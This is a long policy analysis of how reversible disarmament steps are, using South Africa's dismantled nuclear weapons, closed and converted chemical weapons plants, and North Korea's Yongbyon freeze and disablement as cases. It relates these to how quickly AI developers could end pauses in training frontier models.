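On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for each company, none of which is a promise to slow down. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police" in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. If the president cared about a breach, his displeasure could matter to a company that wants government contracts.

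By December 2026, the clearest slowdown to follow these offers was Anthropic's delay in pretraining its next model. Anthropic decided on that delay itself and can end it the same way. OpenAI's halt in September began about a week after Altman's pledge, but an incident caused it. The pilot review that METR and Redwood Research published in October does not show that OpenAI had kept the promise to embed evaluators.

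## South Africa's dismantled nuclear arsenal

South Africa is the only country that has built nuclear weapons itself and then given them up. It destroyed most of what it had used to make them but kept the uranium from the weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, had kept everything they needed to resume, so they could end their pauses by an internal decision.

### From the first device to disclosure

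South Africa's engineers chose a gun-type device, the simplest kind of nuclear bomb, which fires one piece of HEU down a barrel into another so that together they are large enough to explode. The HEU came from the Y Plant, a pilot enrichment plant near Pretoria. According to Stumpf (1995), who headed the state's Atomic Energy Corporation and chaired the committee that dismantled the weapons, construction of the plant began in 1971 and it produced its first HEU in January 1978.

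Engineers finished a first full-scale device in 1977, before they had any HEU to put in it. A second device received its uranium in November 1979. Armscor, the state arms company, then took over manufacture and completed its first bomb in December 1982. By 1989, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *South Africa Nuclear Overview*, the country had six bombs, each with about 55 kg of HEU, and had begun a seventh.

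F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989 and soon ordered a study of how to dismantle the arsenal and join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose members without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them. He approved the plan in principle in November. Operators shut down the Y Plant on February 1, 1990, and de Klerk issued a written order to end the program on February 26. Workers began taking apart the first bomb in July 1990 and had essentially finished the last by the end of June 1991, 16 months after the order.

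South Africa joined the NPT on July 10, 1991. The last HEU went back to the Atomic Energy Corporation on the night of September 5, ten days before the country's inspection agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took effect. De Klerk did not tell parliament about the bombs until March 24, 1993. Stumpf argues that the government had no duty to reveal them earlier, because the treaty applies only from the date a state joins.

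### What South Africa destroyed and what it kept

Workers melted the HEU from the bombs and cast it into ingots. BusinessTech's *South Africa refuses to let go of its nuclear explosives* (2015), which relays an investigation by the Center for Public Integrity, puts the remaining stock at roughly 220 kg, stored in a former silver vault at the Pelindaba research center. That is enough for four bombs of the old design, at 55 kg each. *South Africa's Nuclear Free Decade* (Cirincione, 2004) gives a higher estimate of about 330 kg of weapons-grade uranium and 55 kg enriched to 80%, enough for seven bombs. South Africa has used some of its HEU to make medical isotopes, which may explain part of the difference, but it has never published the exact amounts.

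Engineers took apart the high-enrichment section of the Y Plant and used the empty building for a laser enrichment project designed to make only low-enriched fuel. A larger plant that made fuel for power stations closed in March 1995 because it cost too much to run. Armscor decontaminated its weapons buildings and converted them to commercial work, and its machine tools and presses went to other industries. In July 1993, under IAEA supervision, Armscor filled in two test shafts in the Kalahari Desert that were 216 and 385 meters deep.

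According to Nonpro Archive's *South Africa* (2023), a notice from the time of the inspections, the government said it had also destroyed the drawings and computer software. Outsiders could not rule out that a copy had survived.

The staff are harder to trace. Cirincione mentioned reports that some South African scientists were working in Middle Eastern countries. According to NTI, two South African engineering firms supplied centrifuge equipment for Libya's nuclear weapons program between 1999 and 2003, as part of a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. The Y Plant had used a different enrichment method, but the case shows that the country's private industry could still make such equipment a decade after the bombs were dismantled.

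A 1993 law made it a crime for South Africans to develop nuclear weapons or help others do so. South Africa has since joined two more treaties that forbid it to have them: a 1996 treaty covering Africa and the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which it ratified in 2019. A government that wanted to rebuild the arsenal openly would have to leave all three treaties and repeal the law.

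### How inspectors checked weapons that no longer existed

The first IAEA team arrived in November 1991, 16 months before de Klerk's announcement. South Africa had declared highly enriched uranium metal in an amount that matched six gun-type weapons. Forden (2022), an analyst at Sandia National Laboratories, said in the talk *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament* that this apparently made the inspectors suspicious. But their job was to verify amounts, and they had no mandate to ask what the metal had been for.

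To find out whether South Africa had declared all its HEU, the IAEA team had to work out how much the Y Plant had ever made. In principle, the U-235 in the product equals the U-235 that went into the plant minus the U-235 in the waste and the losses. Three IAEA officials, von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos (1995), describe in *Nuclear verification in South Africa* how the team checked operating and accounting records from the years when the plant was running and analyzed the uranium itself. They acknowledge that the team needed South Africa's cooperation to get into closed plants and see old records.

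The subtraction was imprecise because most of the U-235 was in more than 270 cylinders of depleted uranium waste. Operators had never measured their contents accurately because depleted uranium has little value. If the cylinders held 1,000 kg of U-235 and the measurement could be off by 5%, the error could be as large as 50 kg, about as much U-235 as one of the bombs contained.

For 21 months, the inspectors compared records with declared output, and in September 1993 the IAEA's General Conference accepted the result. Forden says they had also tried to reconstruct the flow of nuclear material through the whole country, but settled for understanding what the plant had produced. The full reconstruction proved impossible, he says, partly because so much uranium had stuck inside the enrichment equipment.

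After de Klerk's announcement, the IAEA began investigating the weapons as well as the uranium, and added weapons specialists to the team, including the American engineer Robert Kelley. In *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, Kelley (2023) estimates that the weapons investigation took about 30 person-days in the field, compared with hundreds for the uranium. South Africa supplied a written account of the program and granted every request to visit a site, but it did not allow questions about its foreign suppliers or the military systems that would have delivered the bombs.

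Most of the weapons records were gone, but inspectors could check whether the surviving parts and documents matched the amount of HEU. For example, if they had found components for ten bombs but only enough HEU for six, they would have known the declaration was false. Forden notes that outsiders still don't know exactly which destroyed components entered the analysis. The team also unexpectedly found HEU at a firing site and traced it to contamination in a workshop that had handled both natural uranium and HEU.

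The IAEA concluded cautiously in 1993 that the evidence was "consistent with" the program South Africa had declared, and it found "no indication" that sensitive weapons components remained in usable form. In 2012, de Klerk claimed more precision than the measurements could support when he said that South Africa could account for "every milli-milli-milligram" (Connecticut Public, 2017). Inspectors would probably have noticed a second arsenal, but they could not have ruled out a few missing kilograms.

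The IAEA did not formally conclude until 2010 that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use or otherwise accounted for. Historians will struggle to recheck the inspectors' work, because in the late 1990s the IAEA lost its files on their daily operations. Some of the files turned up in 2008 but were then shredded.

### How long rebuilding would take

There appears to be no published estimate of how long South Africa would need to rebuild its arsenal. BusinessTech writes that the country could "easily" become a nuclear state again, but gives no timeline. The estimates below start from how long each part of the original program took.

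| Part | First time | Rough time now |
|---|---|---|
| HEU | Seven years from the start of construction to the first output, almost nine to the first loaded device | None for about four bombs; five to nine years if the stock were gone |
| Workshops | About two years, from the 1979 decision to Armscor's opening in 1981 | One to two years |
| Designs and skilled people | About three years, from approval in 1974 to the first device in 1977 | One to three years |

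South Africa would need roughly one to three years to build a first bomb if it used the HEU in the vault and rebuilt the other parts of the program in parallel. Without the HEU, it would need five to nine years, and the lower figure assumes that experience or foreign equipment sped up the work. HEU was also the slowest part of the original program, in which Armscor built bombs at the rate the Y Plant could supply uranium.

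Rebuilding would therefore take years, but perhaps only one or two. Closing the enrichment plants limits how many bombs South Africa could make, but does not delay the first four. The filled test shafts would not delay them either, because the country never exploded a device there and its engineers had satisfied themselves that the design worked by letting the HEU in one device briefly start a chain reaction in a laboratory. Money would hardly be an obstacle, since Stumpf puts the cost of the whole ten-year program at about $200 million at 1995 exchange rates.

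The estimate for people is the weakest. New Paradigms Forum's *Critiquing the “Irreversibility” of Nuclear Disarmament* argues that rebuilding weapons would be "vastly easier" than building them the first time, because everyone knows it can be done. MacKenzie and Spinardi's work on tacit knowledge suggests otherwise, and an engineer who was 30 when de Klerk gave his order is now about 66. But lost skill matters least for a simple design, and Kelley calls South Africa's bombs "extremely elementary". He thought the country was unlikely to build such primitive weapons again. The IAEA stopped its special monitoring of the old equipment in 2004.

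Muti, Christopher and Stott (2023), in *The Role of Verification in Supporting Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament*, measure a step's irreversibility by the time and resources needed to undo it. By that measure, storing highly enriched uranium at home is easier to reverse than diluting it or sending it abroad. They argue that storage can still be part of a highly irreversible package if the state also dismantles its enrichment and metalworking plants, because it would then have to undo several steps and others would have more chances to notice.

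Whether others would notice in time depends on the order of the steps. The HEU is under IAEA inspection, so its removal would soon be noticed. But a government could first build the workshops and train the staff in secret, and take the uranium last. The response window might then be a few months or less, even if the breakout time was two years. An earlier warning would most likely come from South Africa's additional agreement with the IAEA, which since 2002 has given inspectors more power to ask questions and visit suspicious sites.

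An AI developer would be in a similar position if it scrapped its chips but kept its model weights. It could not train a better model, but it could run the old one again as soon as it obtained a modest number of chips.

### The uranium today

American officials have pressed South Africa for years to give up the highly enriched uranium. According to BusinessTech, President Obama twice asked the South African president directly, without success. The officials mainly feared theft. In November 2007, four armed men broke into Pelindaba, entered a control room and shot a worker, though they took no uranium.

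The officials also say South Africa no longer needs the material. It converted its research reactor to low-enriched fuel in 2008 and has exported medical isotopes made without HEU since 2010. Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament* notes that South Africa has sought to protect access to peaceful nuclear technology for states without nuclear weapons. That position may help explain the refusal.

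In August 2024 Gwede Mantashe, the minister of mineral and petroleum resources, confirmed that South Africa still had a stockpile of enriched uranium and had declared it to the IAEA, according to Bloomberg's *South Africa still owns highly enriched uranium, report says* (2024), which cited the news site Netwerk24. He said the level of enrichment was classified.

### Why South Africa stopped, and why others believed it

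South Africa's official explanation for dismantling its bombs is that the threat had gone. It had built them out of fear of Soviet-backed forces, above all the Cuban troops in Angola. A settlement in December 1988 provided for 50,000 Cuban troops to leave Angola and for Namibia to become independent, and Soviet power was declining. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives equal weight to economics, since nuclear weapons were the only obstacle to South Africa rejoining the world economy once apartheid ended.

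In *South Africa's Nuclear Weapon Program*, Pabian (1995) accepts that the end of the threat mattered a great deal, but argues that de Klerk's government must also have been motivated by worry about "nuclear inheritance", the risk that the bombs or their uranium would pass to a radical faction, black or white. No government has officially admitted this.

The timing suggests that the change of leader mattered as well as the change in threat. Pabian shows that South Africa reopened a test shaft in October 1988, two months after a ceasefire in Angola, so the government still wanted the option of a test. The program continued for most of 1989 and ended only after de Klerk replaced P. W. Botha. Fear that a later government would inherit the weapons would explain why de Klerk moved quickly and in secret. It explains less well why South Africa kept the HEU, which Nelson Mandela's government inherited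 in 1994, although under inspection.

South Africa dismantled its weapons in secret, so the dismantling alone could not convince outsiders. Members of the African National Congress, Mandela's party, argued that joining the NPT was not enough either, since Iraq and North Korea had also joined. The disclosure and the inspections that followed gave governments a better reason for confidence. But Forden concludes from South Africa, Iraq and Libya that governments mainly judge whether a country has made a strategic decision to give up its weapons, and that technical findings can at best support that judgment. The UN lifted its sanctions on South Africa in October 1993, about 18 years before inspectors measured the last drum of low-enriched uranium.

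Iraq went through far more intrusive inspections than South Africa and gained less from them. By 2003, Kelley writes, the IAEA had thoroughly documented that Iraq had no nuclear program left, and the United States invaded anyway. Iraq was harder to believe because it had deceived inspectors for years. South Africa had also concealed its former arsenal for its first 20 months in the NPT, but it then voluntarily disclosed it while its government was dismantling apartheid. Trust also affected what countries could keep. South Africa kept hundreds of kilograms of HEU, while the United States removed even a storage cylinder of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process, from Libya.

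## Closed and converted chemical weapons plants

South Africa passed its weapons workshops to commercial industry without any international rule on how far it had to alter them. For chemical weapons, the Chemical Weapons Convention has provided such a rule since it took effect on April 29, 1997. It bans the weapons and sets out what a state must do with the plants that made them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, checks that states comply.

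Chemical weapons plants need many of the same skills and much of the same equipment as plants that make pesticides or medicines. No treaty could remove everything a state would need to start again without also removing its chemical industry. AI developers and their regulators face a similar problem.

### Closure, destruction and conversion

Under Article V of the convention, a state must stop all production as soon as it joins, close its plants within 90 days and begin destroying them within a year. The original members had until 2007 to finish.

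Closing a chemical weapons plant means disabling it. The treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* lets a state make safety repairs at a closed plant but not replace any process equipment. Inspectors fit seals that would reveal a restart and normally give 48 hours' notice before returning.

The annex also uses restart time as a legal standard. A state may temporarily use a closed weapons plant to destroy weapons, but returning it to production must take at least as long as restarting a plant that has stayed closed. The annex sets this standard by comparison rather than in days, so inspectors don't have to estimate how long a restart would take.

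States with more capacity to make the most dangerous agents had to cut more of it early. The annex calls for an agreed level that every state would reach by the end of the eighth year, with any excess destroyed in two equal steps. If the level were 100 tonnes a year, a state able to make 700 would destroy 300 tonnes of capacity by the end of year five and another 300 by the end of year eight. No state would then have much more capacity than the others in the last two years, when abandoning the treaty might otherwise have been most tempting.

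A state can also ask to convert a plant to civilian use "in exceptional cases of compelling need". The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council makes a recommendation, and the conference of all member states decides.

| Route | What the state must do | What can remain | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure | Disconnect production equipment, block pipes, cut off heavy transport | The whole plant, disabled | Seals and up to four inspections a year |
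| Destruction | Physically destroy all the plant's equipment and buildings | Staff, knowledge and the country's other industry | Regular inspections end once the OPCW confirms the destruction |
| Conversion | Destroy specialized equipment and remove special building features | Ordinary buildings and equipment, as well as staff and knowledge | Access at any time for ten years, then as the Executive Council decides |

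As of August 2025, fourteen states had declared 97 production plants, destroyed 74 of them and converted the other 23, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a UN conference. An earlier UN conference paper shows that the states had finished this work by the end of 2018. Seven of the converted plants are still under OPCW monitoring, according to NACWC, India's national authority for the convention. Syria declared another plant in June 2026, which should bring the total to 98.

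These totals cover only what states have declared. Israel has signed the convention without ratifying it, and North Korea, Egypt and South Sudan have not signed.

### The test for a converted plant

A converted plant must be "not more capable of being reconverted into a chemical weapons production facility" than any other plant in peaceful use that doesn't handle the most restricted chemicals. The plant therefore only has to be as hard to misuse as an ordinary one.

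To meet this requirement, a state removes whatever distinguishes the plant from an ordinary chemical plant, but it can keep standard equipment. The annex distinguishes specialized equipment and buildings from the standard kinds found throughout the chemical industry. The specialized category includes the main production line, the machines that fill munitions, and building features that an ordinary chemical plant would not have.

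Conversion therefore removes only some of the equipment, which is one of the five parts of a program. Other articles of the convention address material and permission by requiring states to destroy their weapons stocks and criminalize weapons work. Nothing in the convention removes the chemists or their knowledge, and the chemists may go on working at the same site.

A converted plant is subject to stricter rules than an ordinary chemical factory. The second of the treaty's three lists of chemicals covers those that could be used to make weapons but also have some legitimate uses. An ordinary factory may process these chemicals, subject to declaration and inspection, but a converted plant may not. A converted plant also needs the Executive Council's approval to make other highly toxic chemicals, and inspectors can take samples anywhere in it. A state could still turn the plant back to making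 weapons, but these rules make it harder to do so unnoticed.

### Rabta in Libya

Libya built a plant at Rabta, southwest of Tripoli, in the 1980s with help from a West German company, Imhausen-Chemie. Libya claimed the plant made medicines, while the United States said it made chemical weapons. Libya renounced its secret weapons programs in December 2003, joined the Chemical Weapons Convention early the next year and declared more than 20 tonnes of mustard agent made at Rabta.

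The Libyan government then asked to turn Rabta into a real pharmaceutical plant that would supply African countries with drugs for diseases such as AIDS and malaria. The treaty's deadline for conversions had passed in April 2003, so member states amended the annex to give late joiners up to six years from the date they joined. Libya's request prompted the amendment, which appears as paragraph 72bis in the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* and does not name Libya. States had destroyed or converted every declared plant by the end of 2018, so the work at Rabta must have been complete by then.

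Libya was allowed to keep the Rabta plant even though it had used medicine as a cover story for it. Destroying the rest of Rabta would have set Libya back only by the time and money needed to build a new pharmaceutical plant next door, which it was free to do with the same ordinary equipment. After conversion, inspectors could enter the plant and take samples, whereas in the 1980s outsiders had argued about it from satellite pictures and intelligence reports.

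A stronger objection is that the parity test compares a plant with civilian industry in general, and Libya had little civilian industry. A converted plant there might well be the best one available for a government to misuse, whereas in Germany it would be one of many. Conversion would therefore shorten the restart time more in Libya than in Germany.

Conversion also did not remove weapons that Libya had hidden. After Muammar Gaddafi's government fell in 2011, the new government declared several hundred munitions filled with mustard agent that Gaddafi had concealed from the OPCW.

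### Syria's incomplete declaration

Syria joined the convention in September 2013, several weeks after a sarin attack on Eastern Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 27 production plants, more than a quarter of all the plants ever declared. Within weeks it had wrecked the critical equipment at those plants. The OPCW verified in January 2016 that all the declared weapons were gone, but it could never verify that the declaration was complete. Syria had listed 26 locations, and the OPCW had reason to believe there were about 100 more, according to the Associated Press (2026).

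OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin twice at Ltamenah in 2017. According to Al-Bab (2025), a blog by the journalist Brian Whitaker, it was clear by 2020 that the government had either kept some undeclared sarin or made more. If it had kept some, its restart time was zero because it had never fully stopped. If it had made more, it did so within about three years of shipping out its declared stock, at a plant it had hidden, built or adapted.

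Inspectors gained much better access after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. In March 2026 the OPCW (2026) reported that it had begun reassessing the whole program, including a full inventory of sites and equipment. In May its experts found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Syria's state news agency, SANA, listed 54 aerial bombs like those used at Ltamenah, 25 surface-to-surface munitions like those fired at Ghouta, sarin ingredients, and equipment for mixing and storage. The Ghouta-type munitions suggest that Assad's government had kept some weapons from the start, but they do not show where the sarin used in 2017 came from.

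In June Syria corrected its declaration by adding "a production facility, two storage facilities and munitions", according to its foreign minister, quoted in Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 unfilled aerial bombs. Asharq Al-Awsat reported in November that an OPCW team had just identified more equipment that was probably for producing or using chemical weapons. Defence24's *Assad’s chemical legacy* says 19 of the 26 issues the OPCW has raised since 2014 remain open.

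Some of the people from Syria's chemical weapons program were also still in the country 13 years after the government promised to give up the weapons. The 18 suspects Syria had arrested by May included former experts from its scientific research center.

An estimate of Syria's restart time based on its declared plants would have been far too long, because Syria also had equipment it hadn't declared. Inspectors had suspected this in general terms. The OPCW's director-general said the May discoveries confirmed what his staff had reported repeatedly since 2014, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*. But the inspectors could not find the missing items while the government obstructed them. Any member of the treaty can demand a short-notice inspection of another, and only a three-quarters vote of the Executive Council can stop it. As of late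 2025, no state had ever demanded one, even of Syria.

### How long rebuilding would take

A state that has destroyed its weapons plants can build a new one or adapt a civilian one. It will presumably choose whichever is faster, so:

restart time = min(time to build a new weapons plant, time to adapt a civilian plant)

This rule gives the "equipment" term in the earlier formula. If building a new plant would take three years and adapting a civilian one would take nine months, the equipment term is nine months. Destroying the old weapons plant more thoroughly might raise the three years to four, but the state could still adapt a civilian one in nine months.

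Libya's plant at Rabta took about three or four years to build, with foreign companies supplying much of the equipment and expertise. A country in Libya's position would need such suppliers again, and export controls could slow the work. Iraq is the best-known example of the other route, which is to use existing civilian industry. American investigators who searched the country after the 2003 invasion found no active weapons production, but judged that Iraq could have started making the simplest agents this way within months and nerve agents somewhat later.

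As a rough estimate, a country that has to build a plant would then need two to four years, and one with a capable chemical industry would need a few months to about a year. A plant that meets the parity test belongs in the second group, with the civilian plants. A plant that is closed but still standing could probably restart sooner, and an intact hidden plant could start almost at once.

Estimates also depend on what the state is trying to make. It needs much of the specialized equipment that conversion removes if it wants a large, reliable stockpile and cares about its workers' safety, but less if it wants only enough for one attack and is willing to put workers at risk. Skill still matters in the second case. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had money and trained chemists but never got its large production plant to work as planned.

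### Parity when the technology has civilian uses

Negotiators had little room to set a standard much higher than parity. The convention protects the right to make and use toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes, and requires that inspections not hamper economic development. Making a return to weapons impossible would have meant closing factories that members wanted to keep.

Parity with ordinary civilian plants therefore protects other states only as well as that baseline does. If ordinary plants become more flexible, a converted plant can be modernized to match them and still pass the test, even though both could then be misused sooner. The baseline also depends on inspections of ordinary industry. The OPCW had carried out 4,891 of these inspections by August 2025, about 170 a year across more than 80 countries.

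An AI data center would pass the same test without any conversion. A site that has just trained a frontier model is no more capable of training another than a site with the same chips and network that has only answered customers' queries. It has no equivalent of a munitions-filling line for inspectors to remove. The weights and training code are specific to the developer's work, but the developer can store those files elsewhere and load them again.

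The result would be different if the baseline were an ordinary data center that stores websites and company records. A developer would have to remove its AI chips to match that baseline, and restarting would take as long as getting them back. But those chips also run commercial products, so removing them would shut down much of the civilian industry that a parity standard is meant to leave alone.

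If a parity rule used commercial AI data centers as its baseline, restarting would still take only hours or days, compared with months for a chemical plant. To lengthen that delay, governments would have to restrict what data centers may do or make them worse at training AI than commercial data centers would otherwise be.

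## North Korea's frozen and disabled reactor at Yongbyon

North Korea has stopped making plutonium at its Yongbyon nuclear complex under two agreements and started again after both. The 1994 agreement froze the plants, and the 2007 agreement also disabled them. Inspectors stayed until shortly before each restart, so the restart times at Yongbyon are mostly measured, while those for South Africa and the chemical weapons plants are mostly estimates.

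Three plants at the site work in sequence. A fuel plant turns uranium ore concentrate into metal rods. A small reactor, rated at 5 megawatts of electricity, holds about 8,000 of these rods and converts some of their uranium into plutonium. A reprocessing plant then dissolves the spent rods and separates out the plutonium. The reactor can make about 6 kg of plutonium a year, roughly enough for one bomb.

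### The freeze of 1994 to 2002

Under the Agreed Framework, signed with the United States in October 1994, North Korea stopped work at all three plants and at two much larger reactors it was building. In return it was to get fuel oil and two modern power reactors. IAEA inspectors lived at the site for eight years and monitored the plants with seals and cameras. About 8,000 spent fuel rods stayed in a storage pond. The Congressional Research Service (2004) estimated that they held enough plutonium for five or six weapons.

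The freeze allowed North Korea to maintain the frozen facilities. According to *Disabling DPRK Nuclear Facilities* (Albright and Brannan, 2007), it maintained the reactor and the reprocessing plant but neglected the fuel plant, apparently because it already had a large stock of fresh fuel. The parts of the fuel plant that handled highly corrosive chemicals fell into disrepair after about a year.

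In October 2002 the United States said North Korea had admitted to a secret program to enrich uranium. The American-led consortium that supplied the fuel oil then suspended deliveries, according to the Arms Control Association. On December 12 North Korea told the IAEA it was lifting the freeze. The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) lists the next steps by date. North Koreans cut most of the seals at the reactor on December 21 and had finished at the other plants by December 24. On December 27 the government ordered the inspectors out. It had told them the reactor would restart within one to two months.

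That forecast was about right. PBS NewsHour's *North Korea Moves Fuel to Reopened Reactor* (2002) reported that workers had moved roughly 1,000 fresh rods to the reactor by December 26. The IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2022) dates the restart to approximately January 2003, and the US State Department was publicly criticizing it by February 27. The restart therefore came between three and eleven weeks after the December 12 decision, and at most nine weeks after the expulsion order.

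Plutonium separation resumed almost as fast. North Korea said it had finished reprocessing all the stored rods by the end of June 2003. The reprocessing campaigns it has announced each took four to five months, so this one probably began in late January or February, six to eleven weeks after the decision. An American delegation saw in January 2004 that the storage pond was empty but could not confirm what had happened to the rods.

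The stored rods mattered more for breakout time than the reactor. They gave North Korea enough plutonium for several weapons within about six and a half months of its decision. The restarted reactor ran until spring 2005, and North Korea finished separating the plutonium from that fuel around October 2005, about 33 months after the restart. An outsider who considered only the reactor would have overestimated breakout time by more than two years.

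### The disablement steps of 2007 and 2008

American officials did not want another freeze that North Korea could end so quickly. They proposed disabling the reactor instead, and according to Albright and Brannan, some of the steps American officials proposed would have been close to permanent. One was to spread a neutron-absorbing powder through the reactor's graphite. North Korea would probably have had to replace the graphite before running the reactor again. North Korea wanted steps that destroyed nothing. By September 2007 the chief American negotiator, Christopher Hill, was asking for a package that would take "about a year" to undo.

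North Korea shut the plants in July 2007 and began disabling them in November. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, inspected the work in February 2008. His report, an appendix to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *North Korea and Its Nuclear Program* (2008), lists twelve disabling steps as the North Koreans defined them. The table groups these steps by plant and adds the freeze for comparison. The expected delay for the freeze is North Korea's own figure, and the others come from Hecker and from Albright and Brannan.

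| Measure | Expected delay | Observed result | Cause of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze: seal the plants but allow maintenance | One to two months | Reactor running in 3 to 11 weeks | Engineering |
| Fuel plant (four steps): remove dissolver tanks; remove conversion furnaces; remove casting furnaces and lathes; store uranium powder under monitoring | About a year, if North Korea had to make new fuel | Plant still inoperable in April 2009; later history unclear | Unclear |
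| Reactor: unload 8,000 fuel rods | 6 to 12 months | About 5,500 out by December 2008; reactor running again in August 2013 | Mostly politics |
| Reactor: cut pipes in the outer cooling loop | No more than 6 to 12 months | Cooling system working by August 2013 | Mostly politics |
| Reactor: strip the cooling tower's wooden interior (tower later demolished) | Up to a year | North Korea did without the tower | Mostly politics |
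| Reactor: remove control rod drives | No more than 6 to 12 months | North Korea left this until last and probably never did it | Politics |
| Reprocessing plant (four steps): disable the fuel trolley; cut two of four steam lines; remove crane and door actuators; remove drives of the fuel-cutting machines | "A matter of months" | Running 11 days after the decision, by North Korea's account | Engineering |
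| Bend or sell the unused fuel rods (American list only) | Several months if bent, about a year if sold | North Korea refused | Politics |

North Korea could make its repairs in parallel, so the slowest one determined the total delay. Cutting a pipe that took two months to replace added no delay if new fuel would take ten months. Fuel usually took the longest, so unloading the reactor was the most useful of the listed steps.

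North Korea deliberately unloaded the reactor's fuel rods slowly. At the original rate of 80 rods a day, the job would have taken 100 days and finished in late March 2008. North Korea cut the rate to 30 a day and later to 10, complaining that the other governments were late with fuel oil and that Washington had not removed North Korea from the list of state sponsors of terrorism. The oil was late, according to the Senate staff report. At 10 rods a day, unloading the roughly 2,500 left in December 2008 would have taken until August 2009, and North Korea could start removing the control rod drives only after that. It also kept all the equipment it removed.

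Hecker (2008), in *Technical Assessment of DPRK nuclear program and prospects*, estimated how long North Korea would need to restart the reactor as of December 2008. It could run the reactor within weeks using the 2,500 rods still inside and no cooling tower. Adding 2,000 fresh rods and rebuilding the tower would take about three months. A full load would take 6 to 12 months, because workers would have to adapt fuel made for one of the larger reactors. A restart would take a year or more only if all the fresh fuel were lost. After 13 months of disablement, a partial restart would still have taken about as long as it would have under the freeze.

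### The cooling tower

In late June 2008 North Korea blew up the reactor's cooling tower while an American official watched. It had just handed over a list of its nuclear activities, and the United States responded by easing trade sanctions and starting to remove North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism, according to World Nuclear News' *Yongbyon cooling tower demolished* (2008).

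The explosion destroyed only the shell of the cooling tower, because workers had already removed its wooden interior. The site's chief engineer said the interior would take a year to rebuild, but Hecker thought it would take much less time. North Korea did not need to rebuild the tower, because in 2013 engineers changed the cooling system so that the reactor could run without one. CISAC, a research center at Stanford University, says the reactor then used the Kuryong River for cooling. As with the chemical plants, the restart time depended on the quickest substitute for what had been removed.

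North Korea later made a similar gesture at its nuclear test site. In May 2018 it announced that it had collapsed all the tunnels there. In early March 2022 the IAEA saw excavation begin at one of them, and the work may have been finished by May.

### How long the reversal took

North Korea first threatened to reverse the disablement in September 2008, during a dispute over how outsiders would verify its declaration. It made the IAEA remove its seals from the reprocessing plant and, on October 9, barred inspectors from the whole site. The United States then removed North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. North Korea let the inspectors back in on October 13 and resumed unloading fuel the next day, according to the IAEA's *Application des garanties en République populaire démocratique de Corée (RPDC)* (2009). Hecker saw no urgency in the supposed restart. The episode looks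 more like bargaining, and the threat was believable because North Korea could bring the plant back into operation quickly.

North Korea began reversing the disablement in earnest in April 2009, after the UN Security Council criticized one of its rocket launches. On April 14 the government told inspectors that it was reactivating every plant, and they left two days later. On April 25 it announced that reprocessing had begun. When Hecker saw the four disablement steps at the reprocessing plant in February 2008, he expected them to delay a restart by months. By December he expected a delay of only weeks.

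No inspector was there to confirm the date. Inspectors had also been absent from the plant for 19 days the previous autumn, when North Korea might have made some repairs. But its later announcements are consistent with an early start. By June 13 it claimed to have reprocessed more than a third of the rods. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists calculated that a full load would take four to six months, so 27% to 41% of it could be reprocessed in seven weeks. North Korea reported finishing by the end of August. In AFP's *NKorea needs time to make good on nuke threat* (2009), analysts had predicted that producing plutonium for one more weapon would take three to six months.

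The reactor stayed off much longer. North Korea announced on April 2, 2013 that it would restart the reactor, and the IAEA saw signs of operation from August, about four months after the announcement and 52 months after the inspectors left. If the repairs needed a full year, as the higher estimates from 2008 implied, North Korea chose to wait for at least 40 of the 52 months. It may have done some of the repairs before the announcement, so four months may understate how long they took.

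Experts disagreed widely at the time of the announcement about how long the restart would take. Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA inspections, told VOA it would take four to six months, while others expected up to three years. The main uncertainty was fuel. When inspectors left in 2009, the fuel plant could not make a complete rod with the equipment they had seen there, and there were too few rods in storage for the three full loads the reactor has used since 2013. The IAEA does not know where the rest of the fuel came from.

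### What the freeze achieved

Supporters of the Agreed Framework can point to eight years in which the reactor made no plutonium. At 6 kg a year, it could have made up to 48 kg, enough for about eight bombs. Stopping work on the two unfinished reactors was potentially more important, because the 50-megawatt reactor alone would have made about 60 kg a year if plutonium output rises in proportion to power. The freeze left both reactors standing, but years of neglect made them useless, and North Korea never resumed building either one. The Nautilus Institute's *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* reports that by 2010 a North Korean official called them "ruined concrete structures and iron scrap".

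Critics answer that the freeze preserved what North Korea needed to build a bomb quickly. North Korea kept a maintained reactor, a working reprocessing plant and thousands of spent fuel rods, and it tested a bomb in October 2006. But the rods were already there when the freeze began. Without an agreement, North Korea could have reprocessed them in 1994 or 1995, so the freeze probably delayed those bombs by about eight years. A tougher agreement might have removed the rods, but it is unclear whether North Korea would have accepted one.

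The uranium program is a stronger objection because highly enriched uranium offers a second route to a bomb, one that needs neither the reactor nor the reprocessing plant. The IAEA has found indications that North Korea could make uranium hexafluoride before 2001, and so could do part of the work for enrichment while inspectors were living at Yongbyon. In February 2008 North Korean officials told Hecker's group that no enrichment program existed. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Development and Diplomacy* dates the government's admission of one to June 2009.

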